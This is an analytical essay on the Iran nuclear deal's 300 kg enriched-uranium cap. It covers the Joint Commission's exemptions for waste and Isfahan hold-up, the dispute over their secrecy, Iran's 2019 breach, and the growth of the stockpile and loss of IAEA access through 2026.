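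The legal basis for that exemption is hard to find. The IAEA's report refers to the decision of 6 January 2016, but the only near-20% uranium that the decision expressly calls unrecoverable is laboratory contamination and residue in conversion equipment. The plates might have qualified as solid waste, for which the decision sets no enrichment limit, although calling a fuel plate contaminated waste stretches the term. The December 2015 decision was looser than paragraph 58 on scrap plates, because Iran could receive its next increment after exporting only the new scrap that was not in plates. It also required Iran to irradiate finished fuel assemblies, but not plates whose quality was too low for use in the reactor.

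## Uranium left in the pipes at Isfahan, 2016–2017

The six scrap plates contained less than half a kilogram of uranium. Another plant at Isfahan had an estimated 100 to 200 kg of low-enriched uranium in its pipes and tanks on Implementation Day, between half and nearly all of the cap. Under the waste ruling ten days earlier, this material still counted toward the cap. A year later the Joint Commission approved a way of cleaning the plant that also removed the uranium from the total.

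### The Enriched UO2 Powder Plant

Under the interim nuclear deal that took effect in January 2014, Iran agreed to convert all its newly produced low-enriched UF6 to oxide, and it used the Enriched UO2 Powder Plant to do this. In the usual wet process, UF6 reacts with water to form a solution of uranyl fluoride. The operator adds chemicals that make the uranium settle out as a solid, then heats the solid in hydrogen to get UO2 powder. A separate system processes scrap for reuse. Some uranium stays behind at every stage, as liquid in tanks, crystals in valves or dust in furnaces and filters.

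By May 2015 Iran had fed 2,720 kg of UF6 into the plant and recovered only about 150 kg of UO2, according to *Iran's Stock of Less than Five Percent Low Enriched Uranium* (Albright and Kelleher-Vergantini, 2015). More than nine-tenths of the uranium was still in intermediate forms. Output then rose sharply. Albright calculated from IAEA data that by November Iran had fed in 4,334 kg of UF6 and recovered 2,676 kg of uranium as oxide, which left 228 kg in the process lines.

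That last figure is the difference between two large numbers, so small errors in either change it a lot. Albright assumed that uranium makes up 67% of the weight of UF6. With the more exact 67.6%, the feed contained 2,931 kg of uranium and the remainder is 255 kg, or 12% more. By either figure, the lines alone held more than the cap two months before it took effect.

Iran kept emptying the plant until January and then left it idle under the deal. According to Albright and Stricker, US officials told the Institute for Science and International Security in the summer of 2015 that they fully expected Iran to remove all the low-enriched uranium and export or dilute it. Albright thought the amount left was probably closer to 100 kg than to 200 kg.

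### How much of it could Iran recover?

The IAEA's first report after Implementation Day, in February 2016, did not make clear how much of the hold-up the agency was counting. A footnote included in the stockpile 20 to 40 kg of enriched uranium that Iran had said was recoverable from the plant's lines, but the report did not mention the rest.

The IAEA reported that in April inspectors verified that Iran had recovered 35.7 kg of uranium. It was now oxide powder that Iran could weigh, and it still counted toward the cap. That spring Iran also downblended 6.1 kg of uranium in UF6, apart from the scrap it diluted in May. That Iran bothered with such small amounts suggests it had little room left under the cap.

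Iran was still running its centrifuges. Albright wrote in May 2016 that Iran was reportedly making very little new low-enriched uranium and was instead enriching depleted uranium to the natural level. Uranium at that level did not count toward the 300 kilogram limit, so Iran could operate Natanz without using up its allowance. The Institute for Science and International Security later called this a loophole that the Commission should close.

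Albright expected Iran to ask for an exemption and urged the United States to refuse. He read the deal strictly and held that none of its exemptions applied to uranium already in the plant. He also thought the meaning of "recoverable" was too important to leave to Iran or the IAEA. If only the easily recovered part of in-process uranium counted, Iran could claim the same treatment for larger amounts later, and the test for Iranian-made fuel would become ineffective. He wanted Iran to collect the remaining uranium and ship it out of the country.

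His strongest argument was that extracting enriched uranium from the intermediate products of a conversion plant is "typically straightforward". Iran's recent recovery of 35.7 kg supports this, so the case for calling this uranium unrecoverable was weaker than it had been for contaminated rags and sludge. He also took Iran's wish to keep the uranium as a sign that it still had value, which is less convincing. Removing the last of it might have required dismantling the plant, and Iran had an obvious reason to prefer a ruling that the uranium was unrecoverable, because that would free up room under the limit for new production.

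### The Russian statement and the working group

On 14 July 2016 the Russian news agency TASS quoted Vladimir Voronkov, Russia's representative to the international organizations in Vienna, on two problems facing the Commission. One was heavy water, and the other was enriched uranium that had built up in "the pipes and other devices". He said, "What has been discovered exceeds the allowed limit of 300 kilograms."

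Voronkov's statement, taken literally, was probably wrong about the pipes. Iran eventually estimated the hold-up at 99.9 kg of uranium, equivalent to 148 kg of UF6. With the 35.7 kg recovered in April, the pipes would have held 136 kg of uranium on Implementation Day, or about 200 kg of UF6. Voronkov may have been including the rest of Iran's stock or relying on an Iranian figure that was too high.

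The Commission set up a technical working group that month to consider the plant's hold-up, apparently along with other stocks. On 27 July Iran sent the IAEA a new report on the quantity in the lines. The IAEA concluded that the figure was too high and on 23 August asked Iran to revise it. An overestimate used up more of Iran's allowance under the cap. It also concerns inspectors, because uranium that exists only in the accounts can hide the removal of real uranium. The agency did not suggest that this had happened. It described its talks with Iran as technical and stated in the same report that Iran's total stock had not exceeded the limit.

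Iran did not send the corrected figure of 99.9 kg until 19 February 2017, after the Commission had ruled. The IAEA found the figure consistent with its own assessment.

### The decision of 10 January 2017

All the Commission's members endorsed the ruling, according to the cover letter in the IAEA's *Communication datée du 11 janvier 2017 envoyée à l’Agence* (2017). Its English text, published by Iran Watch, sets out a procedure for the plant:

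1. Iran feeds depleted uranium through two parts of the equipment, the section that turns uranyl fluoride solution into UO2 and the scrap system. It continues until what comes out of each part is at the natural level or below.
2. Once the IAEA has verified this, the Commission treats the uranium still inside the plant as unrecoverable, and it no longer counts.
3. Iran downblends any enriched uranium in the output to the natural level or below.
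4. While this is going on, neither the estimated hold-up nor the output counts toward the cap, for at most 120 days from the start.
5. Iran may not build or operate a facility capable of recovering the hold-up until 15 years after Implementation Day.

If Iran put enriched uranium through the plant again, it could use the same procedure on the new hold-up in those two sections. The Joint Commission also promised that its experts would "engage with Iran's concerns" about the stockpile, which allowed for further requests.

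The procedure skips the front of the plant, where UF6 becomes uranyl fluoride solution. Yet once Iran has flushed the other two sections, the decision applies the label to all the low-enriched uranium held up in the plant. It does not give a reason. Perhaps the front end held very little, because operators can pump gas out of a pipe more thoroughly than they can remove powder.

### What flushing does to the uranium

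A simple model shows why the Commission needed both the downblending and the suspension. Suppose the plant holds 100 kg of uranium at 3.67%, the feed is depleted uranium at 0.3%, everything inside mixes perfectly, and as much uranium comes out as goes in. After F kilograms of feed, the enrichment of the output is

x = 0.3% + (3.67% − 0.3%) × e^(−F/100)

The output reaches the natural level of 0.711% when

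F = 100 × ln(3.37/0.411) ≈ 210 kg

The uranium-235 divides as follows:

- in the plant at the start: 3.67 kg
- added with the feed: 0.63 kg
- left in the plant at the end: 0.71 kg
- in the output: 3.59 kg, or 1.7% of 210 kg

Most of the uranium-235 therefore leaves the plant in material that is still enriched. Diluting this output to the natural level takes about another 510 kg of depleted uranium.

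Until that is done, flushing increases the mass of enriched uranium, which the cap limited. Just before the flush ends in the model, there are 210 kg of enriched output and 100 kg of slightly enriched uranium in the pipes, together about one and a half times the cap. Without a suspension, Iran could have exceeded the cap by cleaning the plant, unless it diluted the output along the way. The 120-day limit also gave Iran a strong reason to finish, because all the material still above the natural level would then have counted toward the cap again.

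Real equipment does not mix perfectly. If the depleted uranium reaches only half the hold-up, the output falls to the natural level after about 105 kg of feed, and 50 kg at 3.67% stays in the equipment. Inspectors sampling the output would conclude that the flush had worked. The remaining 50 kg would be 6% to 7% of the material needed for one bomb.

Albright raised this problem when the decision came out. He preferred the flush to the treatment of the waste, but thought the wording implied that the mixing might be incomplete and reversible. Iran would have to enrich a uniform mixture again, but if the output was a powder containing lumps of enriched uranium, Iran might be able to pick them out.

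This also helps explain the ban on a recovery plant, which Albright had found odd. Iran had to dilute the uranium that came out of the Isfahan plant, while the ban applied to the uranium that stayed inside, where inspectors could not easily check the mixing. The ban was a reasonable backup, but it also supports Albright's suspicion that the Commission did not expect the flush to reach all the uranium.

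He was also uneasy about the provision for future hold-up, and asked whether Iran planned to restart the plant. Iran might have had a legitimate reason to, since making its own fuel for Arak would require enriched UO2 powder. The provision didn't limit the quantity of material or how often Iran could use the procedure. But each use would require a new flush and verification, whereas new waste fell outside the cap automatically.

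### The earlier flush of near-20% equipment

The Commission had used depleted uranium this way once before, in paragraph 4 of its decision of 6 January 2016, which covered the equipment that had converted near-20% UF6 to oxide. The terms of that paragraph were looser. This comparison is based on the French text that the IAEA circulated.

| | Near-20% equipment (January 2016) | Powder plant (January 2017) |
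|---|---|---|
| Target | Hold-up at no more than 3.67% | Output at the natural level or below |
| IAEA verification | Not mentioned | Required before the label applies |
| Deadline | Implementation Day, ten days later | 120 days from the start |
| Output | Not mentioned | Iran must downblend it |
| Ban on a recovery facility | None in the paragraph | Until January 2031 |
| Future hold-up | Not covered | Covered |

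Diluting one kilogram of uranium from 19.75% to 3.67% takes just under five kilograms of depleted uranium, while diluting it to the natural level would take about 46 kg. Iran would have struggled to do the latter across a whole line in ten days. Dilution to 3.67% removed the most dangerous feature of the material but left it enriched, so it would normally have counted toward the 300 kilogram limit. The Commission excluded it from that count by calling the residue unrecoverable.

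### The stock before and after

Iran began feeding depleted uranium through the powder plant on 31 January 2017. The IAEA reported that by 27 May, day 116 of the 120 allowed, inspectors had verified that the output was at the natural level or below and that Iran had downblended the enriched uranium in it. The agency did not say how much depleted uranium Iran used or how much output the plant produced, so outsiders cannot check how closely the flush matched the estimated hold-up.

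The IAEA's figures for the two dates are in kilograms of uranium.

| | 18 February 2017 | 27 May 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| UF6 | 53.6 | 66.7 |
| UO2 | 35.9 | 0.9 |
| Fuel assemblies and rods | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Hold-up still counted | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Scrap | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Counted stock | 101.7 | 79.8 |
| Powder plant hold-up, not counted | 99.9 | Flushed |

For 2016 the agency had reported only that Iran was under the limit, so there is no official total from before the ruling. With the hold-up included, the February stock would have been just under the limit. Murphy (2017), in *Iran's Enriched Uranium Stock Halves After Flirting with Limit*, attributed the lower figure to the uranium that the parties now treated as unrecoverable. But on 18 February the flush was less than three weeks old. The count had halved because of the suspension, and most of the physical dilution may not have happened yet.

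The later fall to 79.8 kg occurred because Iran actually downblended the 35.7 kg of oxide it had recovered from the plant in April 2016. The January decision did not require this. Over the same three months, Iran's stock of UF6 grew by 13.1 kg of uranium, a small fraction of what Natanz could in theory produce (up to 100 kg of UF6 a month, containing 68 kg of uranium).

Iranian officials presented the ruling as permission to produce more. In *Iran*, a report for the Azerbaijani news agency Trend, Karimov (2017) cited the deputy foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, as saying that material cleaned from the pipes would not count toward the 300 kg, so Iran could enrich more uranium. The report mistakenly placed the pipes at Natanz. At full capacity, Natanz would have filled the 99.9 kg of room in about six weeks. Iran produced uranium much more slowly than that, but it did use some of the room. If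 the hold-up had still counted in February 2018, the total reported by the IAEA (2018) would have risen from 109.5 kg to 209.4 kg, nearly 7 kg over the cap.

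## The dispute over secrecy and the publication of the decisions

The January 2017 ruling on the Isfahan pipes became public two days after the Joint Commission adopted it, but the ruling on waste took nearly a year to come out. For the first eight months, hardly anyone outside the governments involved knew about the waste ruling.

On 16 January 2016, the day sanctions relief began, the Obama administration sent Congress confidential papers on the Commission's main decisions. The Commission had made the waste ruling ten days earlier, so lawmakers had no chance to object before the relief took effect.

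### The leak and the denials

The story broke on 1 September 2016, when the Institute for Science and International Security published Albright and Stricker's paper and Reuters reported on it in *U.S., others agreed to 'secret' exemptions for Iran after nuclear deal* (Landay, 2016). Reuters could not independently verify the paper's claims, which came from officials of several governments whom Albright would not name.

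An unnamed White House official told Reuters that the Commission and its role were "not secret" and that the administration had briefed Congress "frequently and comprehensively". Senator Bob Menendez, a Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee and a leading critic of the deal, wrote to Reuters, "I was not aware nor did I receive any briefing". Both statements could be true, because not every senator reads the papers sent to Congress or attends the briefings. At the State Department that afternoon, Kirby could not say when the last briefing took place. He said the sessions were classified as far as he knew, according to the transcript on Iran Watch. If so, a senator who had attended one could not have discussed the details in public.

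In the White House's *Press Gaggle by Press Secretary Josh Earnest and Senior Advisor Brian Deese* (2016), held aboard Air Force One, Earnest acknowledged that he had not read "the precise report". He denied that the deal had taken effect before Iran complied, and said there had never been a calendar deadline, because Implementation Day would come whenever the IAEA had verified Iran's steps. He was right about the deadline, which weakens the suggestion that the powers bent the rules to meet a fixed date. But he did not answer Albright and Stricker's claim that the Commission had decided what counted shortly before the inspectors checked, and that Iran would otherwise have failed. They had not claimed that Iran skipped verification.

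The dispute also came in an election year. RFE/RL's *White House Disputes Report It Exempted Iran From Nuclear Limits* quoted Michael Flynn, an adviser to Donald Trump, calling the deal a weak agreement "full of loopholes".

### Exemption, loophole or clarification

Albright and Stricker used "loophole" only for the heavy water in Oman and called the decisions on uranium and hot cells "exemptions". Kirby denied that there were "exceptions", and the Commission described each ruling as a common understanding of what the deal covered.

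The choice of word mattered because the Commission, as Kirby himself said, could give guidance on the deal but could not change its text. If the waste ruling explained what "stockpile" had meant all along, the deal was still the one that Congress had reviewed and the Security Council had endorsed. If the ruling changed the limit, the governments needed to agree on new terms, and opponents in Congress would have had grounds to demand another review. A reporter compared the Commission to a judge, who cannot change a law but whose reading of it can greatly affect how officials apply it. Kirby deferred to the reporter's "superior knowledge of the law".

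Nobody outside the Commission was likely to settle whether its decisions interpreted the deal or amended it. A court ruling was improbable because the United States regarded the deal as a political commitment rather than a treaty. In treaty law, the line between interpreting and amending is thin because a later agreement among all the parties on what their text means carries weight. An amendment would have needed the consent of the same governments that sat on the Commission, so in practice the label affected public and congressional scrutiny more than it affected who had to agree.

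"Interpretation" describes some of the decisions better than others. The deal expressly let the Commission approve hot cells larger than 6 cubic meters, so the Commission was using a power it had when it allowed 19 of them. The text did not mention low-enriched waste, so the limit could at least be read as excluding it. The decision on laboratory contamination is harder to explain as interpretation, because the deal required Iran to export or dilute near-20% uranium that was not in fuel plates.

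The January 2017 ruling is the hardest to describe as a definition. It excluded material held up in the Isfahan plant from the count for up to 120 days while Iran flushed the plant, and definitions do not normally expire. That part of the ruling was a temporary waiver, although the Joint Commission introduced it with the usual sentence about a common understanding of scope. The bans on recovery plants also look like terms of a bargain, since Iran accepted new restrictions in return for having material excluded.

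Not every ruling favored Iran. The deal already barred it from building or running facilities to turn fuel plates or scrap back into UF6. The French text circulated by the IAEA shows that the Commission's December 2015 decision on fuel plates extended this ban to any part of a recovery line. Both "loosening" and Kirby's claim that no loosening had occurred are too simple as descriptions of the decisions as a group.

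### The release of December 2016

On 21 December 2016 Schmid sent the IAEA eight documents that every member of the Commission had approved. The agency circulated them two days later as INFCIRC/907, listed on its website as *Communication Dated 21 December 2016 to the Agency* (2016). Schmid wrote in her letter that the EU would also post them on its site. VOA's *IAEA Publishes Restricted Documents on Iran Nuclear Activities* (2016) quotes English wording that describes the documents as "merely providing clarifications". Schmid did not explain in the letter why the Commission was publishing them then.

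The next decision came out much faster. The Commission adopted it on 10 January 2017, Schmid sent it to the IAEA the following day on the same terms, and the agency published it as an addendum on 12 January.

| Decision | Date on the document | Days until the IAEA published it |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel plates sent abroad | 24 December 2015 | 365 |
| Waste, laboratories and samples | 6 January 2016 | 352 |
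| Heavy water; large hot cells | 14 January 2016 | 344 |
| Irradiated low-enriched uranium | 18 December 2016 | 5 |
| Hold-up at Isfahan | 10 January 2017 | 2 |

The timing suggests that the Commission expected to lose control of the documents. Trump was to take office in four weeks, and The Weekly Standard's *U.N. Agency Publishes Secret Iran Deal Docs On Exemptions Obama Admin Dismissed* cited recent reports that his administration intended to publish them. Leading Democratic senators also favored release. In *Assessing the Iran Deal*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Albright (2017) commended the Commission for publishing the documents and credited Trump's election, pressure from groups like his own, and demands from Congress. By publishing first, the Commission could attach its own account of what the documents were. IRNA reported that Iran's foreign ministry posted seven of the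 documents in English the same day, so Iran seems to have had few objections by then.

The documents confirmed that the Commission had made the decisions described in the September paper. They also contained conditions that Albright and Stricker had not reported, including the ban on recovering uranium from waste and the requirement to store it under safeguards. Those conditions would have given Kirby better evidence in September, but the administration was keeping the texts confidential.

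A less noticed paper in the set was relevant to the argument over breakout time. It described how to measure the output of Iran's centrifuges and put the first-generation machine at about 1 SWU a year. Outside experts had disputed that figure, but Iran and the other parties had approved it.

### The case for confidentiality

The administration's simplest defense of the secrecy was the deal's own rules. Under Annex IV, published by the EEAS, the Commission's work was confidential "unless the Joint Commission decides otherwise". Reporters pressed Kirby on whether all the members had opposed publication. He did not know, but the Commission decided by consensus, so any one member could keep a document secret by withholding agreement to publish it.

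Kirby's broader reason was that diplomatic discussions are normally confidential. Negotiators can offer compromises more easily when opponents at home are not following each one. Albright described an episode to the House subcommittee that illustrates the risk of disclosure. In late 2016 Iran wanted to import 950 tonnes of natural uranium from Kazakhstan. An official from one of the six powers told Albright that the uranium was on offer as part of an arrangement to get Iran to downblend the Isfahan hold-up. Britain blocked the import against Washington's wishes, and Iran then made the matter public and named Britain. A government that expects to be named publicly may be less willing to speak frankly, or to object at all.

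Some of the information was also sensitive in itself. The UN Security Council resolution calls for protecting the commercial, technological and industrial secrets that the IAEA learns through safeguards. Detailed centrifuge designs could help another country build the machines.

These arguments justify closed meetings and some redaction, but they are weaker grounds for withholding the decisions. Judges deliberate in private and publish their rulings, and the Commission could have done the same. It had already published selectively in January 2016, when it asked its coordinator to release the application form and guidance for countries that wanted to sell nuclear goods to Iran. Technical secrecy did not require it to withhold whole documents either. One of the eight was a template for describing Iran's centrifuges, with nine design features for eight models and an X in place of each number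 or material.

### The case against it

Albright and Stricker reported that other experts had defended the secrecy by arguing that Iran might walk away from the deal if the exemptions became public and that secrecy was routine in arms control. They answered the second argument by pointing out that the administration had promised unprecedented transparency. Officials then refused to explain decisions they called harmless, which made those decisions look worse than they might have otherwise.

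December's release partly tested the first defense. Iran stayed in the deal, and less than three weeks later the Commission agreed on another ruling and published it. It is harder to say what publication would have done in January 2016, when the lifting of sanctions was days away and opponents in Washington would have gained something specific to attack. That may be why a politician would want to wait, but it is a poor reason for keeping the rule from the people judging whether the deal worked. *Iran's Nuclear Veil*, an essay from Iran Watch, accused the administration of wanting to avoid scrutiny of the agreement's flaws, but because the Commission decided by consensus, the outcome doesn't show which member insisted on secrecy.

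Secrecy also made precedents difficult to contest. In the Commission's meetings, Iran could cite an earlier ruling, but independent specialists could not examine the ruling's technical basis before the next request. Albright and Stricker therefore wanted the United States to refuse any further exemption unless the Commission published the decision and its reasons at the same time. By January 2017 the Commission was publishing its decisions promptly, but still without the reasons.

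### What stayed unpublished

The December documents set out rules but give almost no inventories. They give no total for the stock, so they could not have shown that Iran had kept within its limit, although VOA reported that they indicated this. They also omit how much uranium was in the waste or the laboratories, how anyone had established that it was unrecoverable, and Iran's own proposals to the Commission. In April 2017 Albright noted that no published decision covered the later shipments of heavy water to Oman, and that much of the key information was still secret. He also complained that the IAEA was reporting too little.

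The agency's quarterly reports were much more detailed before Implementation Day. Al-Monitor (2016) described the old reports as accounting for every gram of enriched uranium and every centrifuge rotor. Albright relied on such data in 2015 to estimate how much uranium was left in the Isfahan process lines. He could not repeat the estimate during 2016 because the agency did not break down the stock and reported mainly that the total had not exceeded the limit.

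Amano said in March 2016 that critics had misunderstood the change in reporting. He explained in Iran Watch's *IAEA Director-General Yukiya Amano Comments on IAEA's Reporting Requirements on Iran* (2016) that the earlier reports rested on Security Council and IAEA Board resolutions that were now "terminated". The IAEA (2016) cited the Board's decision to that effect in its first report under the new arrangement. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which contained the new mandate, asked the Director General to report at any time if he had reasonable grounds for concern about Iran's compliance. Heinonen pointed out in his memo for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2016) that Tehran had wanted less detailed reports for years.

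Amano's explanation accounts for the change of format better than for the missing quantities. The agency published quantities again in February 2017, under the same Security Council mandate as the year before. The Commission had by then released its counting rules, and Amano gave this as the reason. It would have been awkward for the agency to publish a table of what counted while the definition was confidential.

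The reports' lack of detail mattered more because officials used them to answer critics. Both Kirby and Earnest cited the IAEA as the independent authority that had found Iran in compliance. Albright told Congress that the agency only verified and reported, and that judging compliance was the job of the Commission and its member governments. In 2016 those governments wrote the counting rules, kept them confidential, and then cited the agency's finding that Iran was within the limit. Outsiders could not check the rules or the calculation. From February 2017 they could follow most of the calculation every quarter, but the amounts of uranium in the waste and the laboratories remained unpublished.

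## Past the limit: from the 2019 breach to a stockpile nobody can measure

Outsiders could watch Iran's stock approach the cap because the IAEA had resumed publishing figures in 2017. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Later that month the stock was 123.9 kg of uranium, 79 kg below the limit, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report Confirms Iran's Compliance with the JCPOA*. Iran stayed under the limit for another year, holding 174.1 kg on 20 May 2019, and exceeded it six weeks later.

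### The breach of July 2019

After withdrawing, the United States issued waivers that let foreign governments and companies continue certain nuclear projects in Iran without facing its sanctions. On 3 May 2019 it renewed some and ended others. The State Department's *Advancing the Maximum Pressure Campaign by Restricting Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2019) warned that sanctions could now apply to anyone involved in taking enriched uranium out of Iran in exchange for natural uranium. In the same fact sheet, the department insisted that Iran keep to its nuclear limits, including the cap, even though these exchanges removed the surplus.

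The Arms Control Association pointed out in *Understanding the U.S. Moves on JCPOA Nonproliferation Project Waivers* that Iran could still comply by downblending. But it thought the administration was trying to provoke a breach, and it expected Iran to argue that sanctions kept it from meeting the limits. Complying would have taken little physical effort. On the day the IAEA found Iran over the cap, about 16 kg of depleted uranium would have been enough to dilute the excess. However, downblending undoes the work of enrichment, while exchanging the enriched uranium had at least brought in natural uranium. By then Iran was also getting few of the economic benefits it had expected from the deal.

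On 8 May 2019, exactly a year after the US withdrawal, Iran announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the limits on enriched uranium and heavy water, as AFP's *Iran's stocks of nuclear materials still within limits* (2019) reports. It cited paragraphs 26 and 36 of the deal, which Iran interpreted as allowing it to stop meeting its commitments if the other parties did not meet theirs. On that reading, going over 300 kg was a lawful response to the American withdrawal.

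The IAEA gave a breakdown of the stock in May and again on 1 July, in kilograms of uranium.

| | 20 May 2019 | 1 July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| UF6 | 153.2 | 184.1 |
| Oxides and intermediate products | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Fuel assemblies and rods | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Liquid and solid scrap | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Total | 174.1 | 205.0 |
| Limit | 202.8 | 202.8 |

Iran was over by 2.2 kg, about 0.3% of the low-enriched uranium that one bomb takes. All the growth was in gas.

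### Whether the exemptions mattered

The IAEA calculated the 205.0 kg figure using the same three Joint Commission decisions it had applied while Iran was under the limit. A stricter count would have put Iran over the limit sooner. The stock grew by an average of 0.74 kg a day between May and July, so counting another 10 kg of uranium in waste would have brought the breach forward by about two weeks. If the waste held 108 kg, as Albright and Stricker's estimate implies, a full count would have passed the limit by early 2018, though Iran would probably have enriched less or downblended more to stay under it. The hold-up at Isfahan made little difference by 2019, because the flush should have brought most of that uranium down to the natural enrichment level.

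Excluding more material from the count would have delayed the breach. The 4.3 kg in fuel assemblies and rods still counted toward the limit. If the Commission's working group had approved that fuel, Iran's total on 1 July would have been 200.7 kg, just under the cap, and at the same rate Iran would have crossed it three days later. If the Commission had excluded everything except gas, Iran would have had about 25 more days.

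The exemptions could therefore affect when Iran breached the limit, but they had nothing to do with its decision to do so. The governments had spent three years arguing over sludge, residues and pipes, but Iran exceeded the limit with new gas from Natanz, the easiest material in the account to measure. Nobody disputed the figure, and Zarif announced the same day that Iran had passed 300 kg (IRNA, 2019).

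### From 205 kilograms to 9.9 tonnes

A week later Iran also abandoned the 3.67% enrichment limit. On 7 July it gave the IAEA new design information for Natanz that provided for enrichment up to 5%. By 10 July it was enriching to 4.5% and had 213.5 kg, and on 30 August the agency reported a stock of 241.6 kg, according to CGTN's *Iran goes further in breaching nuclear deal, IAEA report shows* (2019).

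The Iran Primer judged these steps reversible and too small to change breakout time much, since Iran would have had to quadruple its low-enriched stock. One bomb takes 740 to 840 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67%, which roughly agrees with that judgment. Iran passed that amount within months. On 20 May 2020 it had 1,571.6 kg, according to Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organization. That was nearly eight times the cap and enough for about two bombs.

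In January 2021 Iran resumed enrichment to 20%, and in April it began enriching to 60%, which no state without nuclear weapons had done before. The IAEA's last estimate of the whole stock, for 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, was 9,874.9 kg of uranium. Of this, 9,040.5 kg, or 92%, was UF6. The remaining 834 kg, in oxide, fuel, scrap and similar forms, was by itself four times the old cap.

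The agency also listed the gas by enrichment level. The third and fourth columns of this table are calculated with tails at the enrichment level of natural uranium, and the last column is based on the 5,060 centrifuges the deal allowed, each producing 1 SWU a year.

| Enriched up to | Uranium in UF6 | Needed for one bomb | Bombs it could supply | Time to enrich enough for one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
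| 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 1,920 kg | 1.2 | 151 days |
| 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 580 kg | 10.4 | 86 days |
| 20% | 184.1 kg | 130 kg | 1.4 | 31 days |
| 60% | 440.9 kg | 42 kg | 10.5 | 8 days |

The agency gave only the upper end of each range, so the numbers of bombs are upper estimates.

### Why total kilograms stopped being informative

The times in the table come from the standard formula for separative work. With P, T and F again standing for the masses of product, tails and feed,

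SWU = P·V(xp) + T·V(xt) − F·V(xf), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)]

For one bomb from uranium at 60%, the plant takes in 41.8 kg, produces 27.8 kg at 90% and leaves 14.1 kg of tails:

27.8 × 1.758 + 14.1 × 4.869 − 41.8 × 0.081 ≈ 114 SWU

Starting from 3.67%, the same calculation gives about 1,460 SWU, nearly 13 times as much. The calculation leaves out the time to set up the cascades and fill them with gas, so eight days is a minimum for a plant of that size.

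The total weight of the stock reflects almost none of this. The stock of June 2025 weighed only 18% more than the 8.4 tonnes of enriched uranium that Iran shipped to Russia in 2015. But the 2015 shipment could have supplied about ten bombs, with more than three months of further enrichment for each. The 2025 stock could have supplied up to 23, and a plant of the same size could have enriched the uranium for the first in little more than a week.

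The uranium enriched to 60% was 4.5% of the total weight. If Iran had given up all its gas enriched to 5% or less, the total would have fallen by 85%, and Iran could still have made ten bombs at the fastest rate.

Dilution would even have pushed the total the wrong way. To bring 440.9 kg from 60% down to 3.67%, an operator has to add about 8,390 kg of natural uranium:

440.9 × (60 − 3.67)/(3.67 − 0.711) ≈ 8,390 kg

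The result would be 8.8 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, up from less than half a tonne and 44 times the old cap. It would still be enough for ten bombs, but each would require 13 times as much further enrichment. Because the deal measured the stockpile by mass, this large improvement would look like a twentyfold increase. Once Iran had abandoned the 3.67% limit, the number of kilograms meant little without the enrichment level.

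### How inspectors lost the count

Inspectors lost track of the stock in stages. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra transparency measures. Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants under the older safeguards agreement, but the IAEA could no longer verify the entire stock on any one day, and its quarterly totals became estimates based partly on information from Iran. In June 2022 Iran removed the agency's monitoring equipment. This affected the tracking of centrifuges most, because the agency no longer knew how many Iran was building or where they went.

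That gap matters more when the uranium is enriched to 60%. A hidden plant with 1,000 of the centrifuges assumed above would need almost a year and a half to make enough material for a bomb from uranium enriched to 3.67%, but only six weeks from uranium at 60%.

Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear facilities over 12 days in June 2025, destroying or badly damaging its known enrichment plants. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. The 440.9 kg is therefore an estimate for the morning the bombing began, and inspectors have not been able to determine how much survived or where it is, as RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) explains.

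Britain, France and Germany then used the deal's procedure for restoring the earlier UN sanctions, which returned in late September 2025 over the objections of Iran, Russia and China. The restored Security Council resolutions require Iran to suspend all enrichment. They contain no allowance like the 300 kg limit, and the Joint Commission, which decided what counted toward that limit, no longer functions.

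The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a second war. In March Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said the agency believed that the tunnels at Isfahan held much of the uranium Iran had enriched to 60%.

The agency could confirm little in its confidential report of 13 November 2026. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing started. They have never seen the plant or its design plans, and the agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats told Reuters they believed it was in the same tunnels where the agency expects to find much of the uranium, though one senior diplomat said its location was unknown. The tunnels may therefore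 hold both the uranium and a plant for enriching it further.

Iran told the agency that inspection talks could not proceed while Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). It also worried about leaks, since Washington had offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program. The concern has some basis, because an attacker could use a full inventory of the stock to choose targets. But Iran is still a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and owes the agency an account of its uranium even under threat. Iran affirmed a "firm commitment" to resume its safeguards duties once conditions allowed, and the agency suggested "technical and gradual measures" for bringing inspectors back.

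The Associated Press reported that Bushehr was the only facility inspectors had been able to visit lately, most recently from 12 to 15 September. The enriched uranium that inspectors can still check in Iran is therefore the Russian fuel for Bushehr's reactor, enriched to 4.5%, which the 2015 deal did not count toward the 300 kilogram limit.

### Counting uranium that may be buried

The 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% makes 652 kg of UF6, the form kept in gas cylinders. UF6 is solid at room temperature, and this amount would fill about 130 liters, less than an ordinary bathtub. Operators have to divide it among many small containers to prevent an accidental chain reaction. These are easy to move, and some may have been in tunnels whose entrances later collapsed. Others may have broken open. UF6 reacts with moisture in the air to form solid uranyl fluoride, so uranium from a broken container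 would be mixed with dust and rubble but still enriched to 60%.

Iran, or a government eager for a deal, might propose calling such material unrecoverable and not counting it, as the Joint Commission did with waste in 2016. The case would be far weaker this time, because recovering uranium from the waste would have taken a chemical plant, while reaching an intact cylinder under a collapsed entrance takes only digging. The 2016 exclusion also required Iran to keep the waste under IAEA safeguards, which inspectors cannot apply to cylinders they have not seen. Satellite images can show whether anyone is excavating an entrance, but not what is behind it.

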